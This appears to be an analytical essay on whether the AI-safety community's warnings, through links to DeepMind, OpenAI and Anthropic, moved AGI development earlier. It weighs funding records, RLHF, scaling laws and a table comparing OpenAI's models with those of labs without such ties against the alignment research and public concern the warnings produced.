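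Yudkowsky is much harsher about OpenAI than about DeepMind. According to Big Think, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that on the day OpenAI launched, he realized humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". In another interview, he said OpenAI had come out of a conference on the risk of an AI disaster, apparently the one in Puerto Rico, and called it "the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought its founders had prepared for a secret elite getting hold of AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it properly. If he is right, the community convinced the founders that AI was important but didn't convince them of its views on what to do about it.

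### From a warning to a result

The warnings brought AGI closer only if four things happened: they interested particular people, that interest led to funding, the funding led to a lab, and the lab got results sooner than others would have. Someone who is 80% sure of each step, and treats the steps as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four happened (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Plenty of evidence shows that the community's writing interested people who later built AI. Legg wrote on SL4 and commented on LessWrong. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a newspaper profile of Yudkowsky, reports that employees of top AI companies routinely admit that his Harry Potter novel inspired their choice of career.

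It is less clear that warnings attracted them. By Hagey's account, Legg first took superintelligence seriously when Yudkowsky spoke at Webmind in 2000, but people disagree about what Yudkowsky wanted then. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel remembers that Yudkowsky came to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky's book dates his first doubts to 2001, but he was already changing his mind in September 2000, so Goertzel may be right if the visit came late that year. If it came earlier, Legg was listening to an enthusiast, and DeepMind owed more to the promise of superintelligence than to a warning about it. Goertzel also says that Webmind was already explicitly trying to build AGI, so Legg worked for a company with that goal before he heard the talk.

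Investment records support the claims that interest led to funding and that funding led to labs, though the sums were small. Thiel backed DeepMind after meeting its founders through the Summit. Torres also blames Tallinn for investing in DeepMind and then leading Anthropic's first round, but Tallinn's fund did not take part in DeepMind's first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. Anthropic's first round was small compared with later investments. By mid-2024, according to Salon, Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic and Microsoft $13 billion into OpenAI. Once AI looked profitable, the labs could raise money without relying on investors who had read Yudkowsky.

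The last step in the argument, that results came sooner because of a lab, is mostly conjecture. The blogger henryaj makes the best case for it in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, using two examples from OpenAI. He is an effective altruist and worries that people like him helped build what they feared.

One example is training with human feedback, which Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei developed as a safety method. People compare two of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that score highly. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.

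In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT used the same method, so research intended to make AI safer had made it much easier to sell. But henryaj goes too far in saying the two men invented the method, because researchers at the University of Texas had trained programs from people's approval and disapproval in 2008. Any company that wanted a polite and useful chatbot would have had a strong reason to try something similar.

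His other example is scale. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, reported that language models' errors fall predictably as they get more data, computing power and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This made it less risky to spend millions on a single model. According to Hao's history of OpenAI, which henryaj quotes, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand graphics chips, and Amodei pushed to use all of them to train one model. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some wanted to go more gradually. Other leaders backed him, and the result was GPT-3.

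This is probably the best candidate for a result that came early because of someone with ties to the community, but it owed little to the community's theories. In a discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky credited Amodei with something like an advance prediction of what GPT could do. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions of his own, around 2008 to 2015, about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could not think of anything in particular. O’Sullivan, who blames talk of superintelligence for a great deal, calls the community's theories "utterly disconnected from the actual development of AI systems".

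Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had also published much the same finding in December 2017. They found that accuracy in translation, speech recognition and image recognition improves predictably with more data and larger models. Amodei had worked at Baidu's Californian lab before he joined OpenAI. The Baidu researchers had no evident ties to the community, but unlike OpenAI, they did not commit a supercomputer to pursuing their finding.

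### What would have come anyway

The opposing case is that the superintelligence community supplied none of the people, methods, chips or data behind the result that convinced the technology industry that neural networks worked. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto entered a competition to recognize objects in photographs. Allowed five guesses per photograph, their neural network was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They trained it for about six days on two graphics chips made for video games, using more than a million photographs that Fei-Fei Li and other university researchers had collected and labelled. The basic training method was from the 1980s, and the chips were cheap because millions of people played games.

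Large companies moved quickly too. Google had started a deep learning group in 2011. Baidu bid for Hinton's team in the auction that Google won, and Facebook opened a lab under the French computer scientist Yann LeCun in December 2013. LeCun has long dismissed fears of superintelligence. Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's group and later led Baidu's research, compared such fears in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly all its competitors.

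These companies had motives that didn't depend on philosophy. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* cites Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks the fear of missing out is the strongest driver of the race.

Steven Byrnes, a commenter on the LessWrong post, separates the institute's attempt to build AI from its warnings. He would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat the institute, since DeepMind took a very different technical path and probably expected the institute to build nothing powerful. But he sees a strong case, at least at first sight, that the warnings shortened the time until superintelligence. He adds that he was not around at the time, and that about a quarter of his comment is devil's advocacy.

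AI has only one history, so nobody can check what would have happened without the community. Labs with no ties to it offer a comparison, although a poor one, because they read the other labs' papers and competed for the same staff. It is like a medical trial in which the patients who should get no treatment keep borrowing pills from those who do. With that caution, the dates at which they matched OpenAI are still informative:

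| OpenAI's system | Rough match from a lab without such ties | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters (February 2019) | Nvidia's Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion (August 2019) | 6 months |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (May 2020) | Huawei's PanGu-α, 200 billion (April 2021) | 11 months |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Baidu's Ernie Bot (March 2023) | Under 4 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Meta's Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 16 months |
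| o1, which reasons at length before it answers (September 2024) | DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |

Some of these matches make the follower look closer than it was. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but far less training, and Ernie Bot was weaker than ChatGPT. More importantly, the gaps measure how long it takes to follow. Huawei's researchers already knew from GPT-3 that a model of that size would work, and following a proven approach is faster than finding it. Without OpenAI, these companies might have taken much longer than the table suggests.

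Work that came before OpenAI's models is better evidence, because nobody could have copied it from them. In January 2017, more than a year before the first GPT, Google researchers described a language model with up to 137 billion parameters, although it used only a small part of them for each word. Google was already moving toward spending millions on training language models, though henryaj doubts that anyone besides OpenAI wanted to. By January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Google also had a capable chatbot called Meena, which it did not release to the public.

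OpenAI probably had more effect on when companies released chatbots than on when they could build them. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison quotes from the trial exhibits, Altman favoured one step partly because it would discourage others from releasing "similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new projects to get funding. ChatGPT, released two months later, had the opposite effect, and Google rushed out a competitor, Bard, within four months.

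All this suggests that the warnings had a modest effect on timing, perhaps one to three years. Founding a lab later would not have delayed its results by as long, since it would have had cheaper chips and more published research to build on. But the founders also argued that AGI was coming anyway, and used this to justify starting their labs. henryaj compares them to the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept his work on nuclear chain reactions secret until he feared that Germany was building a bomb, and then urged the United States to build one first. Germany never came close to building one, so the belief that somebody else will build a technology can start a race even when it is false. O'Sullivan argues that the belief in AGI then reinforces itself, because investors and researchers move to what seems to be the future and leave other kinds of AI with too little money and too few people.

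### Who leads, and what they say

The community may have had more effect on who leads the race than on when it started. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, an interview with Mounk, Mallaby said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with the idea that it would be safer. He also said that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety. LeCun founded Facebook's lab without promising to be safer, so a lab did not need that promise to recruit good researchers.

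Achiam (2023), a researcher at OpenAI, defended this outcome shortly after Altman returned as chief executive. He thought Altman's record on safety was far from perfect but much better than the most likely alternatives. He had strongly opposed selling AI in 2019, so he was not an obvious defender, but he disclosed that he would gain financially if OpenAI did well.

Holden Karnofsky, who had moved to Anthropic, made a similar case in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. He said that if Anthropic slowed down, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He thought that by staying in the race, Anthropic could develop cheap precautions for others to copy, try out rules that regulators might later impose, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. His point about competitors is plausible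 for any single lab, but every lab can make it about the others, and none will slow down if they all reason this way.

### What the warnings bought

Even if the warnings brought AGI forward, they also created most of the early field of alignment research, and that benefit may have outweighed the harm. Suppose that the community moved AGI from 2035 to 2032 but raised the number of people working on its safety from 50 to 300, starting in 2015. The world would then get 5,100 researcher-years of work before AGI (300 × 17) instead of 1,000 (50 × 20). It would be much better off if the research succeeds, but much worse off if the research fails and people could have used the three lost years to agree on laws. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown, but disagreements about the community's record are often mainly about whether the research works.

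MIRI's own judgement of its research is bleak. MIRI (2025) describes more than twenty years of mainly technical work, followed by a turn around 2022 to warning the public. In April 2022, according to TIME (2023), Yudkowsky announced a new mission called "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at zero. Training with human feedback has been far more useful than MIRI's research, but its good and harm are even harder to weigh, because it both made models better behaved and helped to sell them.

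The other possible benefit is public concern. Yudkowsky told TIME that when he went on a podcast in February 2023, he expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened. The next month he wrote an article calling for a total halt to the development of powerful AI, and it came up at a White House press briefing. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. In 2026 Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* observed that the public increasingly believes the companies' predictions of powerful AI and is appalled by what they imply.

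The community was not the only cause of this alarm. Hinton developed his fears outside it, and left Google in May 2023 to speak about them freely. Yudkowsky had been giving much the same warning for about twenty years, but large audiences began to listen only after ChatGPT came out.
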